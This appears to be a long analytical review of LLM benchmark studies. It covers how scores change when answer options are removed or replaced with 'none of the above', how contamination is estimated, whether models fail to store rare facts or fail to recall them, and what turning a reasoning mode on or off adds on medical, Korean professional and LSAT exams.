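| Qwen 3.5 35B | 85.0% | 54.8% | 30 |

The twelve paired models' average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Blind guessing accounts for only about six points of the 31-point drop. The larger models' lead grew from 10.1 points to 13.4, but Nananukul and Kejriwal note that it did not grow when measured in odds.

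When the answer options were removed, scores fell by 36 points on MedMCQA, where most questions ask for a single fact, by 29 on the patient cases in MedQA, and by 28 on those in MedBullets. If the drop is measured in the odds of a correct answer instead, MedMCQA falls between the other two. The options therefore seem to raise scores on both recall and reasoning questions, and it isn't clear that they help more with one type than the other.

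Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that much of a multiple-choice score reflects skill at using the options. They are probably right, but the 31 points overstate how much. Some questions make little sense without their options, such as one from MedMCQA that asks for "the true statement" about a molar. Others have several right answers. One asks which of the following is a tool for gene editing, and the keyed answer is CRISPR. A model that wrote "zinc-finger nucleases" would also be right but might well be marked wrong.

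The models also wrote less without the options. Qwen 3.5 9B used its reasoning mode in the multiple-choice test, where it averaged about 5,700 tokens per question, including the prompt. Without options it averaged about 530. Scores fell most for the two medical models, MedGemma 4B and 27B (40 and 38 points), which the researchers take as a sign that medical training makes models rely more on options. But without options these two averaged only about 200 tokens per question, including the question, so they can have written little or no reasoning. Qwen 3.7 Plus averaged almost 2,000 tokens without options, and its score fell 29 points.

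Lasik and colleagues avoided the first problem by removing the options only from questions that can be answered from their text alone. The best of their 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 63% on these questions, compared with 75% on the full exams with options. The two sets of questions differ, so the 12-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of removing options, but it is much smaller than 31 points. Marking adds more uncertainty, because the model that graded these answers had a kappa of only 0.65 with medical experts.

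### Reconstructing a hidden question

To look for signs that models had already seen the questions and answer options, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the four options and asked it to write the question. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the model's question tested the same thing as the original. The larger models succeeded on 21.6% of questions on average and the smaller ones on 14.4%. Qwen 3.7 Plus did best, at 26.8%.

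Models also answered more accurately when they could reconstruct the question. With answer options, they scored 88.4% on the questions they reconstructed and 81.0% on the rest. Without options, they scored 62.9% and 48.4%. If the models reconstructed these questions from memory, the differences would suggest that exposure raised their scores.

Further checks in the same study suggest that some questions are easier both to infer and to answer. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 successful reconstructions, and both judged that 107 could have been inferred from the options and textbook knowledge. Neither run found a distinctive detail from the original, though this is weaker evidence than it seems because the prompt had told the models not to invent patient details. Stronger evidence comes from comparing different models on the same question. Those that reconstructed it were not detectably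 more likely to answer it correctly, with an odds ratio of 1.07.

A model that fails to reconstruct a question may still have seen it in training. Web pages usually print the question before the options, so the model could have learned which answer follows a question without being able to work backwards from the answer to the question.

Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore also gave the models the first half of each of 180 questions and asked them to complete the text exactly. Only 10 of 2,160 completions were nearly word for word when the prompt named the question set, and 4 were when it didn't. The models seem to have memorised little of the wording, though they could still remember a question's answer without remembering its exact text. Older tests gave more worrying results on other questions. The paper cites work by Deng and colleagues, who hid one wrong option from MMLU questions. GPT-4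 supplied the missing option's exact wording 57% of the time, which is hard to do by inference.

Errors in the answer key can also help show whether a model memorised it, since a model that had would repeat them. Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 keys and, after a second review, judged 22 to be plainly wrong. All twelve models missed 18 of those 22 questions. Whenever all of them missed a question, they mostly agreed on another answer, as in FinExam-10K. But the check covered only 60 of the 1,448 questions that every model got right, which is where memorised errors would be.

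Estimates of exposure also need a baseline from questions the model could not have seen. Lasik and colleagues estimated exposure with a quiz in which a model picks the original question from among altered copies. The estimates for Llama-3.3-70B were 17.5–18% for Polish exams from 2015 and 13.5–18% for exams from 2026, which were too recent to be in its training text. Most of the 2015 estimate could therefore be false positives. A web search for 194 questions from a 2023 exam found 169 of them but the right answer in only 36 cases, so a model may have seen many questions without their answers.

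### Replacing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answer to each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and left the other options unchanged. The technique came from an earlier paper, *None of the Others* (2025). A clinician confirmed that the new option was the right choice for 68 of the questions. In March and April 2025, the researchers gave six models both versions, with a prompt to reason step by step.

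| | Right out of 68, original | Right out of 68, altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (chat) | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (chat) | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (chat) | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

These figures come from the paper's table, but its text assigns the middle three drops differently, with 33.8 points for Claude, 36.8 for Gemini and 26.5 for GPT-4o. In both versions, the two reasoning models lost less than any chat model, which fits the common account.

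Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions, because the medicine hasn't changed, so a drop suggests pattern matching. But the task has changed, because the model now has to reject all the other options instead of just recognising the right one. A model that correctly rejects each of three wrong options 95% of the time, with independent errors, will reject all three only 86% of the time.

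Rejecting every option is especially hard when a question asks for the best one, as medical questions often do. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, a guide for examiners, warns against using "none of the above" where options are not absolutely true or false. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the name for an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. If "a fetus" is removed from the options, "an embryo" looks close enough. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models generally choose the least incorrect option. On an ordinary exam, a model can do this after reasoning well and get full marks.

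People find the altered format harder too. In *Welche Rolle spielen Distraktoren in Multiple-Choice-Aufgaben für die Testqualität?*, Klapproth (2025) randomly assigned 128 students to one of three versions of a 30-question quiz on politics and history. Students averaged 75% on the original version. In the second version, "none of the above" replaced the right answer in 20 questions and a wrong answer in ten, and students averaged 49%. In the third, it replaced the right answer in ten questions and a wrong answer in 20, and students averaged 44%.

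The students' losses of 26 and 31 points are similar to those of the chat models. But the quiz tested factual knowledge, so the losses are weak evidence about the students' ability to reason. They are also only roughly comparable with the losses on the medical questions, because the students answered different questions, online and unsupervised. A fair baseline would require doctors to answer the same 68 questions in both versions, and Bedi and colleagues did not collect those answers.

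### Reluctance to choose "none of the above"

Some of the models' losses occur because they tend to avoid the new option. Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU questions and found large drops when "none of the above" was the right answer, but scores close to normal when it replaced a wrong one. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7% when it was the right answer. The wording also mattered. GPT-4o-mini scored 49% when the option was worded to mean that none of the options was correct, and 38% when it was worded "Answer not found".

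Tam and colleagues recovered most of the loss by training Llama 3 8B on questions that included "none of the above" as an option. The model's score on questions where that option was right rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions barely moved (63.2% to 63.6%). Its general ability had hardly changed, so a lack of ability probably didn't cause most of the original drop. On questions where the option was wrong, its score fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, so some of the gain came from choosing the option more readily.

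The drops were also smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. In mathematics, a model can calculate the answer and find that it isn't among the options. The size of a drop thus depends on whether a question has one definite answer, and many questions with one definite answer are multi-step calculations.

Results from 2026 show how much a model's tendency to choose "none" can distort its score. Lasik and colleagues made the same substitution in Polish exams, replacing the correct answer with "none", and required models to answer immediately. On the English version of the final medical exam, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 82.6% to 14.1%, below the 20% expected from guessing. On the Polish version, MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 33.5% to 61.0%, which Lasik and colleagues attribute to a habit of choosing "none".

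A better test includes questions where "none of the above" is right and others where it is wrong. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) used 70 cases, with the option right in 18 and wrong in 52. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of the 18 and none of the 52. A model called Laya chose it in 9 of the 18, but also in 32 of the 52. If the test had included only the 18 altered cases, Laya would have looked about twice as good as Luna. Some recent models choose the option more often when it is right. In *DialToM* (2026), a test about conversations, GPT-5 chose it 62–87% of the time when it was right and at most 2% of the time when it was wrong.

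Choosing the correct option doesn't prove that a model reasoned its way to it. On the English questions in *RealFin* (2026), a finance test, several models, including the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B, correctly chose "none of the above" more than 85% of the time. Their scores fell to between 8% and 30% when their explanations also had to support the choice.

### Current models without a reasoning stage

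Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, also tested recent models, making the substitution in 2,382 medical questions. They made 23 models answer immediately, without chain of thought, and 21 lost accuracy. Qwen3.8-27B fell from 78.6% to 68.4% and Gemma4-31B from 82.3% to 65.9%. The problem therefore persists in recent models. Even among the questions that Qwen3.8-27B had originally answered correctly, it got 27% wrong after the change.

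Still, it lost 10.2 points overall without writing any reasoning, close to the 8.8 points DeepSeek-R1 lost with a full chain of thought. The questions were different, and R1's drop comes from only six questions, so the two models can't be ranked. But a model can evidently have a small drop without writing a chain of thought, and R1's may be partly due to other differences between it and the chat models. Neither Du and colleagues nor Lasik and colleagues let the models reason before answering, so these newer results can't confirm that reasoning models lose less than chat models.

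## Rare facts: missing from the model or hard to retrieve

A model that has never seen an exam question may still have read the fact the question tests, whether once or thousands of times. When a model gets a rare fact wrong, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but be unable to retrieve it. The difference matters for the common account because writing out steps might help a model retrieve a fact it has learned, but cannot supply a missing one.

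### The older view

In 2022, researchers mostly blamed errors on rare facts on missing knowledge. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when ten documents matched and more than 55% when 10,000 did.

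To check whether frequency was the cause, they then trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents that matched a sample of questions. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that originally had many matching documents. Human annotators who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions about rare facts, so those questions were not harder in other ways, at least for people.

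Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, wrote 14,000 questions about simple facts and used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and a version of GPT-3 scored 19%. They concluded that larger models mainly memorise more of the popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy improved more steadily with size, but so slowly that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM has, to match people on rare facts.

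Both groups took wrong answers as a sign that the model had not memorised the fact. Neither tested whether the model could produce the same fact when given better cues.

### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each, and gave them to 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with reasoning on and off. For GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemma 3 models, which have no trained reasoning stage, they used a prompted chain of thought. Each model answered each question eight times and passed the question if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

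Two of the ten questions test whether a fact is encoded, meaning that the model can reproduce it in a context like its training text. One gives the model the Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and asks it to continue. The other gives the same passage followed by a question. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either one. Reasoning is always off for both questions, so that the model has less chance to work out an answer it hasn't stored.

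Another four questions test whether the model knows the fact without seeing the passage, and here it must pass all four. They ask for the fact in both directions, with two wordings for each direction. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

One of Calderon and colleagues' examples is that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. The encoding test would be a passage about Oasis that stops just before the name of the club. A direct question asks where Oasis first played, and a reverse question asks which band first played at the Boardwalk. Depending on the results, the fact gets one of five profiles:

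| Profile | Passes either encoding test | Knows the fact without reasoning | Knows it with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

A model with the last profile might reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, and so guess correctly. A model that recalls the fact with thinking might write much the same text, going over the band's early days until the name of the club comes up, but the encoding test distinguishes the two.

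### Most facts are stored

| | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 (chat) | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B (chat) | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B (chat) | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

The strongest models, GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but recalled fewer than three quarters of them with reasoning off. The smallest model could complete only 14% of the passages, so the context alone doesn't reveal most of the answers, though a larger model may be better at guessing from it.

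Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. GPT-5 directly recalled 83% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the order was reversed, but only about 65% in both directions. Exam questions usually test a fact once, in one direction. A model that recalls the club where Oasis first played, but not the band when given the club, fails at recall by this definition but might still get the mark.

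Answer options hide some of these failures too. In the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. A model can therefore recognise an answer that it cannot produce, which may be one reason scores fall when researchers remove the options from medical questions.

Calderon and colleagues' figures for Gemma 3 suggest that larger models store more facts and also have better access to them, although the researchers argue that increasing a model's size does not necessarily improve access. The 1-billion-parameter version directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, the 4-billion version 24%, the 12-billion version 37% and the 27-billion version 47%. The number of recall failures grew only because the larger models had encoded many more facts.

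### Rare facts are harder to recall

To compare rare facts with popular ones, Calderon and colleagues used the fifth of facts from the least-viewed Wikipedia pages and the fifth from the most-viewed. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro, with the last two rows calculated from the published figures:

| | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |
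| Further encoded facts recalled with reasoning | 20.1 points | 11.3 points |
| Share of recall failures that reasoning removed | 55% | 73% |
| Odds ratio, with reasoning over without | 2.9 | 4.3 |

The gap between rare and popular facts is 5 points in encoding and about 21 points in direct recall. Out of 100 rare facts, the model lacked five or six and had stored another 35 that it couldn't directly recall. Out of 100 popular facts, it lacked at most one and couldn't directly recall about 15. Most of the extra failures on rare facts were therefore failures of recall. (In relative terms the order reverses, since a rare fact was 11 times as likely as a popular one to be missing but only 2.3 times as likely to be stored and not recalled.)

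The older studies may still have been right about their own models. In the three smallest Gemma models, rarity affected encoding at least as much as recall, and the models of 2022 may have been similar. The 2026 results show that the reason models miss rare facts has changed as models improved. A recent model may contain a fact that a 2022 model lacked and still fail to recall it when asked.

Encoding and recall may also not be separate abilities. The encoding test gives around 100 words of context and the plain question far fewer, so the two tests could measure one memory with stronger and weaker cues. A model would then produce well-learned facts on both tests, but half-learned ones only on the test with more cues. This is Shallice's objection to single dissociations. Even if there is only one kind of memory, though, a better cue can bring out a half-learned fact but not an absent one.

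### What reasoning recovers

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and fewer than 20% of those not encoded. Few of the facts should need any inference, since each links two things in one step, so the chain of thought seems to help the model find what it has stored, perhaps by supplying cues like those in the original passage.

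The chat models gained less from a prompted chain of thought. The published shares imply that GPT-4.1 recovered about 34% of the facts it had encoded but could not recall directly, and Gemma 3 27B about 21%. With reasoning off, GPT-5 directly recalled four percentage points less than GPT-4.1, so its advantage in recalling these facts appeared only when it could reason first.

All these gains are somewhat overstated. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as recovered if the model recalls it only with reasoning, but they don't subtract facts that it recalls without reasoning but loses with it. They report that such losses occur.

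They also conclude that reasoning helps most where direct recall is weakest. This holds for rare facts when the gain is measured in percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. But reasoning removed a smaller share of the failures on rare facts than on popular ones, and it raised the odds of success by less. The extra points would still raise the score on an exam full of rare facts, but they are not evidence that reasoning is especially suited to such facts, because popular facts had much less room for improvement.

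Reasoning raised scores a lot on questions that only ask for a fact, and this result matters more for the common account. A reasoning model's lead on an exam could come largely from better recall, even on questions labeled "reasoning".

### Facts with two accounts

Sources sometimes disagree about a fact, and a model may have been trained on both versions. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) collects 1,094 questions about such facts from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. One question is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. A model shows complete recall if it gives every verified account and nothing false.

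The best of 32 models, Kimi-K3, did this on 52.4% of the questions. It gave some but not all of the accounts on another 45.3%, and it gave no verified account or added a false one on only 2.4%. Strong models can therefore recall something about nearly all of these facts. The facts are less obscure than their origin suggests, though, because the researchers kept a question only if authoritative public sources also supported both accounts.

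Whether a model gave both accounts depended mainly on how widely documented the less common one was. Pan and colleagues counted the documents in their collection that supported each account. When the less common account had one standard deviation more support, complete recall was about 15 points higher. When the dominant account had more support, models failed outright less often but gave one-sided answers more often. These are associations, and the document counts only approximate each model's training data.

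Reasoning raised complete recall from about 31% to 45% for GPT-5.6-Sol and from about 10% to 22% for GPT-OSS-120B. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models gained at most 4.4 points, and the two smallest did slightly worse with reasoning on, by 0.64 and 0.37 points. Pan and colleagues suggest that in small models, more deliberation can suppress the less familiar account. In two examples, the model did decide that one version was the consensus and dropped the other. But the declines amount to seven and four questions out of 1,094, which could easily be chance.

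A model may also omit an account it has stored. If it gives only 26 August, it may have stored the other date but treated it as a mistake. Giving one version is right on most exams, since the answer key accepts only one. But the model will be marked wrong when the key uses the less common version, as with a national guideline that departs from international practice.

### Rarity and steps need separate tests

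To separate the effect of rare facts from that of many steps, a test needs questions of all four kinds, as in these invented examples from tax:

| | Common facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| One step | The standard rate of sales tax | The filing deadline under a little-used provision |
| Several steps | The tax due after applying five textbook rules in turn | The penalty for a client who missed that deadline, given the client's income and earlier filings |

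If only the number of steps mattered, a model's scores would fall only from the top row to the bottom, whereas if only rarity mattered, they would fall only from left to right. Giving the same questions to a chat model and a reasoning model would show which of the four kinds of question has the largest improvement in scores.

Questions with more steps usually need more facts. Suppose that a model combines facts perfectly and recalls each one independently, at Gemini 3 Pro's direct rates of 84.6% for popular facts and 63.3% for rare ones. On questions that need three facts, it would score about 61% if the facts were popular and 25% if they were rare. Going from one fact to three would lower the score by 24 points with popular facts and 38 with rare ones. The model would look bad at multi-step reasoning, especially about obscure subjects, even though its reasoning was flawless. A fair test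 would therefore also include a separate question for each fact, so that the score on the whole question could be compared with the score expected from those answers.

The closest study to this design, *MINTQA* by He, Hu and colleagues (2024), uses general knowledge. They built 17,887 questions from chains of one to four facts. One question asks for the highest point in the country that hosted the 2010 Winter Olympics, which requires identifying Canada and then Mount Logan. They called a fact popular if it occurred at least 50 times in Wikipedia and unpopular if it occurred fewer than ten times. They also wrote a separate question for each link in a chain. They tested 22 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and prompted them to answer directly without a chain of thought.

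| Share of popular facts in the question | Steps | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 or 2 | 89.1% |
| Two-thirds | 3 | 3.2% |
| Half | 2 or 4 | 87.8% |
| One-third | 3 | 30.0% |
| One-quarter | 4 | 14.7% |
| None | 1 to 4 | 63.4% |

These scores can't separate the effect of rare facts from the effect of extra steps, because rarity and the number of steps vary together. The set has no chains of three or four popular facts, so chains made only of popular facts have at most two steps. On the three-step questions, GPT-4o oddly did far worse when two of the three facts were popular than when only one was, and no model scored much above 6% on questions with two popular facts. The answers to all 4,664 three-step questions use only 228 different words, so many questions probably share their last step, and one wrong or disputed fact could invalidate hundreds of them.

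### Professional exams

No exam study appears to have the four-way design. Fan and colleagues came close to varying only the number of steps in their law questions, but did not measure how rare the law was. In medicine, researchers have studied the two causes separately. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) tested one-step medical facts and found that errors were concentrated in categories with many rare terms, such as "swallow syncope" (fainting on swallowing). It checked the terms' rarity in PubMed, an index of medical papers. *BioHopR* (2025) provides biomedical questions with several steps and several right answers, because most medical question sets require only one step.

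Developers rarely disclose their training data, but exam researchers could estimate a fact's rarity from public text, because facts that are common in one large collection of web text are usually common in another. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each trivia question in five public text collections. The rankings by document count were very similar across collections, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97.

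Still, results from WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues' question set, may not carry over to professional exams. Developers favour Wikipedia as a source of training text, and its facts often appear on other sites. A dosing table in a Japanese guideline or a rule in a subscription-only tax manual may appear in very few sources that developers can collect. Models probably encode less than 95% of such material, so missing knowledge may still cause many exam errors.

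Page views are also a rough measure of a fact's rarity, because they reflect readership rather than how often the fact appears in training documents. They also apply to a whole page, and a famous person's page can contain obscure facts. What counts as obscure depends on professional training. *Fact or Guesswork?* gives asterixis as an example of an uncommon term, but medical students learn this flapping tremor of the hands as a standard sign of liver failure.

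Calderon and colleagues kept only facts with a single answer that doesn't change over time, but some professional facts, such as guidelines and tax rates, do change. A model may have stored several versions of them and have to pick the current one. Many exam questions also depend on a rule with conditions and exceptions, which is harder to test by removing one name from a passage.

Researchers could use the same method on professional texts, and Calderon and colleagues designed their question-writing process with other collections in mind. It might show why every model missed those kidney questions in Japan. A researcher could give GPT-5 the relevant page of the Japanese guideline, cut off just before the answer. If GPT-5 completed the page correctly, the fact was probably already in the model, and a better prompt or longer reasoning might have retrieved it. If not, the model would probably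 need to be given the guideline.

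## Turning reasoning on and off in the same model

A reasoning model may beat a chat model on an exam because it has stored more of the facts. Comparing the same model with its reasoning mode on and off rules out this explanation. The weights don't change, so the stored facts, model size and training text are the same in both conditions.

The gain from turning the reasoning mode on does not measure reasoning alone, although some researchers read it that way. A reasoning stage also helps a model recall facts, and models sometimes still reason with the mode off.

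### What "off" means

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, in which a marker in the prompt turns reasoning mode on or off. With the mode off, Qwen3-8B left the space for its reasoning empty but reasoned in the answer itself, with remarks such as "wait". Another model, used as a judge, detected reasoning in at least 92% of the answers from three sizes of Qwen3 with the mode off. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 1,365 tokens with the mode off and 7,451 with it on. Turning the mode off therefore reduced the reasoning but usually did not eliminate it. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) similarly describes the off mode as a softened form of thinking.

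Hidden reasoning when the reasoning mode is off can make the gain from reasoning look too small. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained three versions of the same base model, one only on long reasoning, one only on short answers, and one on a mixture of the two. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the mixed model scored 86% with the mode on and 77% with it off, a gain of nine points. The reasoning-only model scored 87% and the short-answer model scored 53%, a difference of 34 points. Exam questions that ask for a single fact may prompt less hidden reasoning than mathematics does.

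The gain can also look too large if a developer trains a model mostly with the mode on, because the model gets little practice answering with it off and may do badly that way. Later training can shift the off score too. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the improvement from training with the mode off to reasoning that leaks into the answers.

Researchers also differ in whether they ask a model for a single letter or a step-by-step explanation when its reasoning mode is off.

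### Korean professional exams

*From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest on/off comparison on professional exams. Its test, KMMLU-Pro, has 2,822 questions from recent exams for 14 Korean professional licences. To pass, most licences require 60% overall and at least 40% in each subject. The table gives the gain in points from turning reasoning on, calculated from the paper's scores, for the largest Qwen3 model, EXAONE 4.0 32B from the Korean company LG, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

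| Licence | Qwen3-235B | EXAONE 4.0 32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial scrivener | 5.1 | 2.0 | −5.6 |
| Lawyer | 3.3 | −4.0 | 2.7 |
| Public labour attorney | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Patent attorney | 11.9 | 9.2 | 11.0 |
| Public accountant | 13.5 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Tax accountant | 12.2 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| Customs broker | 8.8 | 17.0 | 7.5 |
| Damage adjuster | −0.8 | 6.7 | −7.5 |
| Appraiser | 5.1 | 14.3 | 7.7 |
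| Doctor of Korean medicine | 7.6 | 15.6 | 5.6 |
| Dentist | 6.5 | 10.1 | 2.6 |
| Pharmacist | 3.0 | 4.8 | −1.1 |
| Herb pharmacist | 3.3 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| Physician | 3.3 | 3.3 | −0.7 |
| All questions | 6.1 | 7.7 | 3.2 |

All three models gained at least nine points on the exams for public accountants and patent attorneys. Hong and colleagues attribute the accountancy gains to calculation. The models gained little or lost points on the exams for lawyers, labour attorneys and judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents.

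A ceiling effect may explain the small gains in pharmacy and medicine, where the models already scored 84% to 94% with reasoning off. EXAONE gained only 4.8 points on the pharmacist exam, but its odds of a right answer rose by a factor of 1.5, nearly as much as in accountancy, where it gained 10.6 points. A ceiling effect can't explain the small gains on the exams for lawyers and scriveners, because the models scored only 38% to 56% on them with reasoning off.

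Missing facts would explain the law results, since reasoning can't supply the wording of a Korean statute the model never stored. But EXAONE gained 15.6 points on the exam for doctors of Korean medicine, which must also be full of specialist facts and presumably has little calculation. The model may have stored much of that material and needed the reasoning stage to find it.

The results for single licences are uncertain. Claude's two largest losses were 11 of 198 questions on the scrivener exam and 9 of 120 on the damage adjuster exam, and Hong and colleagues mark neither as statistically significant. The pattern also varies within one model family. The smaller Qwen3-32B lost 2.4 points on the accountancy exam, where Qwen3-235B gained 13.5. When Hong and colleagues gave Claude and Qwen3-32B progressively more room to reason, overall scores rose, but scores on the scrivener and herb pharmacist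 exams barely rose.

The researchers asked for a chain of thought even with reasoning mode off, so the gains reflect the difference between prompted and trained reasoning. For some models, including Qwen3-235B with reasoning on, they also tried instructions in both Korean and English and kept the better result. This accounted for 1.2 points of Qwen3-235B's gain, about a fifth of the total.

### An exam that needs little knowledge

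The Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an entrance exam for American law schools, requires no legal training. Its logical reasoning questions give a short argument and may ask which assumption it depends on, and its reading comprehension questions ask about a passage. The questions supply nearly everything a candidate needs, so better recall of specialist facts can explain little of any gain from turning reasoning on.

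In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on 1,037 questions from ten past tests, with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on added 3.4 points for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Claude.

| | Off | On | Gain in points | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, logical reasoning (633) | 95.3% | 99.1% | 3.8 | 26 | 2 |
| GPT-5, reading comprehension (404) | 95.8% | 98.5% | 2.7 | 12 | 1 |
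| Claude Opus 4, logical reasoning (633) | 94.0% | 97.9% | 3.9 | 28 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4, reading comprehension (404) | 97.5% | 97.8% | 0.2 | 5 | 4 |

Almost all of Claude's gain came from logical reasoning questions, which Ku describes as a dissociation. The difference between Claude's two gains is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. A ceiling effect is more likely, because Claude missed only ten reading questions with reasoning off. Turning reasoning on corrected five of those and introduced four new errors. GPT-5's two gains differ by only about a point, which could easily be chance.

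The models may have seen these ten tests in training, so Ku also used the April 2025 LSAT, which became public after their training data ended. With reasoning on, both models scored about as well on it as on the older tests, and Ku takes this as evidence against memorisation.

With reasoning off, however, both models scored lower on the new test than on the old ones. Claude fell from 95.4% to 90.9%, and GPT-5 from 95.5% to 93.5%. Exposure to the old questions could explain this, because a model that had memorised some answers could give them without reasoning. But the new test has only 77 questions, so the differences could also be due to chance. If exposure did inflate the scores with reasoning off, the benefit of reasoning is larger than the main results suggest. On the new test, reasoning added 5.2 points for GPT-5 and 7.8 for Claude.

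### Fast answers as a measure of knowledge

In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) turned this kind of comparison into a general method for separating knowledge from reasoning. They borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking, and had each model answer every question both ways. For the fast answer, they told the model to give a single letter with no explanation, and for the slow one, to go through a long process of analysis, checking and revision.

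The accuracy of the fast answers, *A*, is their measure of knowledge. The change in accuracy under slow thinking, δ, is their measure of reasoning. They divide δ into two parts. Slow thinking corrects a share *c* of the wrong fast answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones, which they call overthinking. So:

δ = (1 − *A*) × *c* − *A* × *s*

Meta's Llama 8B, for example, scored 60.3% on the fast answers. Slow thinking corrected 40.0% of its wrong answers, which added 15.9 points, but changed 17.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, which subtracted 10.4. The net gain was about 5.4 points.

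The researchers tested 15 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on the MMLU questions, which they grouped into 13 subjects. Slow thinking added an average of 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics, 8.6 in chemistry and 0.5 in biology and medicine. It lowered scores by 0.9 points in law, 1.4 in history and 3.0 in political science. They conclude that reasoning helps in subjects that need it but can hurt in subjects that depend on knowledge, because it can't fill gaps in knowledge and it introduces errors.

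However, 14 of the 15 were chat models prompted to reason. The exception, Alibaba's QwQ 32B Preview, gained in 12 of the 13 subjects. In law it gained 10.5 points, while a chat model of the same size from the same company lost 2.3. The losses in law and history may therefore have more to do with the models' lack of training in reasoning than with the subjects.

Yang, Gao and Wu also compared models of different sizes. From the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) to the largest (70 billion), fast accuracy rose from 35.1% to 81.1%. The gain from slow thinking rose from 0.1 points in the smallest model to a peak of 5.4 in the 8-billion version, then fell to 1.3 in the largest. In the results of their 2025 paper and the abstract published in 2026, they say that size improves knowledge more than reasoning, though the 2025 paper's conclusion mistakenly says the reverse. They also found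 that the larger models were mainly more "prudent". Slow thinking spoiled 52.6% of right answers in the smallest model and 7.2% in the largest, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose only from 29.4% to 38.1%.

A ceiling effect alone could shrink δ as fast accuracy rises. Guessing could also contribute. With four options, a model that scores 35.1% probably knows about 13% of the answers and guesses another 22% correctly. If it guessed again on those questions in the second attempt, it would lose three-quarters of the lucky answers, or 46% of all its correct answers. The same calculation gives 6% for the largest model. These figures are close to the reported 52.6% and 7.2%, so the apparent growth in prudence may mostly be a decline in guessing.

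The researchers compared the models' internal activity under the two prompts as further evidence that the two abilities are separate. The activity was similar in the lower layers and diverged in the higher ones, so they place knowledge in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher. But the higher layers might differ anyway between a model about to write one letter and a model about to write an essay.

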